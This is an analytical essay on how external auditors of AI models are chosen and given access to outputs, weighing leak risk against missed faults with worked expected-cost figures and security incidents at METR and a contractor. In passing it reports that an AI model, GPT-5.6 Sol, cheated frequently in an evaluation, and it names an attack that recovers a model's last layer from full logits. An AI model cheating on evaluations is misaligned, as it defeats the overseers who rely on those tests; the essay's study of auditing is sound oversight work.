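Any of these deciders can admit someone who leaks the outputs or exclude someone who would have found a serious fault. Stricter rules make the first error less likely and the second more likely. Both risks can easily arise with the same auditor, as METR shows. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, others tried and failed to reach its internal data through an address that METR had accidentally left exposed. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case.

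Barring any organisation that had a key stolen in the past year would have prevented METR's June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which uncovered frequent cheating. It would also give auditors a reason to hide such incidents, whereas METR chose to publish its own. It would be better to base eligibility on what the attackers reached and what the organisation did afterwards. METR, for example, says it increased its investment in security.

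What the decider stands to gain or lose affects how strict it is. In an invented example, an applicant has a 2% chance of leaking outputs, which would cost the company $20 million, and a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause $100 million of harm. The expected cost of admission is $400,000 and the expected benefit is $5 million, so the public should want the applicant admitted. But if the company would bear only 5% of that harm, its own expected benefit is $250,000, and it does better by refusing. A company bears the full cost of leaks but often shares the cost of faults with everyone else. Making it liable for more of the harm would narrow the gap between its interests and the public's.

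Letting the provider choose the auditors should protect best against leaks, because the provider loses the most from them. But that interest doesn't guarantee careful vetting. People reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview using the login of someone at a contractor that Anthropic itself had hired.

Provider choice is weaker at admitting people who will find faults. Even without rejecting anyone, a company can keep auditors from finding faults by giving them the wrong version of the model. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on it.

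A regulator with Article 92 powers can overrule a company that wants to hide a particular model. But it will use few experts on few occasions, so it may miss faults that someone it didn't consult would have found. Legal duties guard against leaks more firmly than a contract does, but a regulator that evaluated several companies would hold outputs from all of them, so one break-in could expose more than a theft from any single company's auditor.

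Accreditation gives organisations a strong reason to prevent leaks, since those that lose it could lose every client at once. It does less for auditors who tend to find faults, because if companies still choose their own auditors, an accredited critic may wait years for an invitation. A scheme meant to provide tough auditors would therefore have to assign them to companies, for instance at random.

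An independent gatekeeper has the least reason to exclude a critic, because a bad finding doesn't hurt it and it doesn't need the company's fees. But it may know less about what the outputs reveal. An official who had never heard of the attack on a model's last layer might think 5,000 lists of full logits are harmless and approve them. The company's right to object can help catch such mistakes, as long as somebody else rules on the objection.

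Letting rejected applicants try a second decider would help more than perfecting the first one. Suppose each decider wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants and wrongly admits 5% of those who would leak. If their errors are independent, a second chance cuts wrongful rejections to 0.3² = 9% and raises wrongful admissions to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Among 100 applicants of whom two would leak, that admits on average about 21 more good auditors and 0.1 more leakers. Real deciders would often reject people for the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller.

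The second decider can offer different outputs from the first. If a company considers a researcher too risky for full logits, the researcher could still receive scores for four answer choices or read raw reasoning on a company laptop. Bucknall and Trager's principle of limiting access to what a project requires allows this and would turn many refusals into disagreements about particular output fields.
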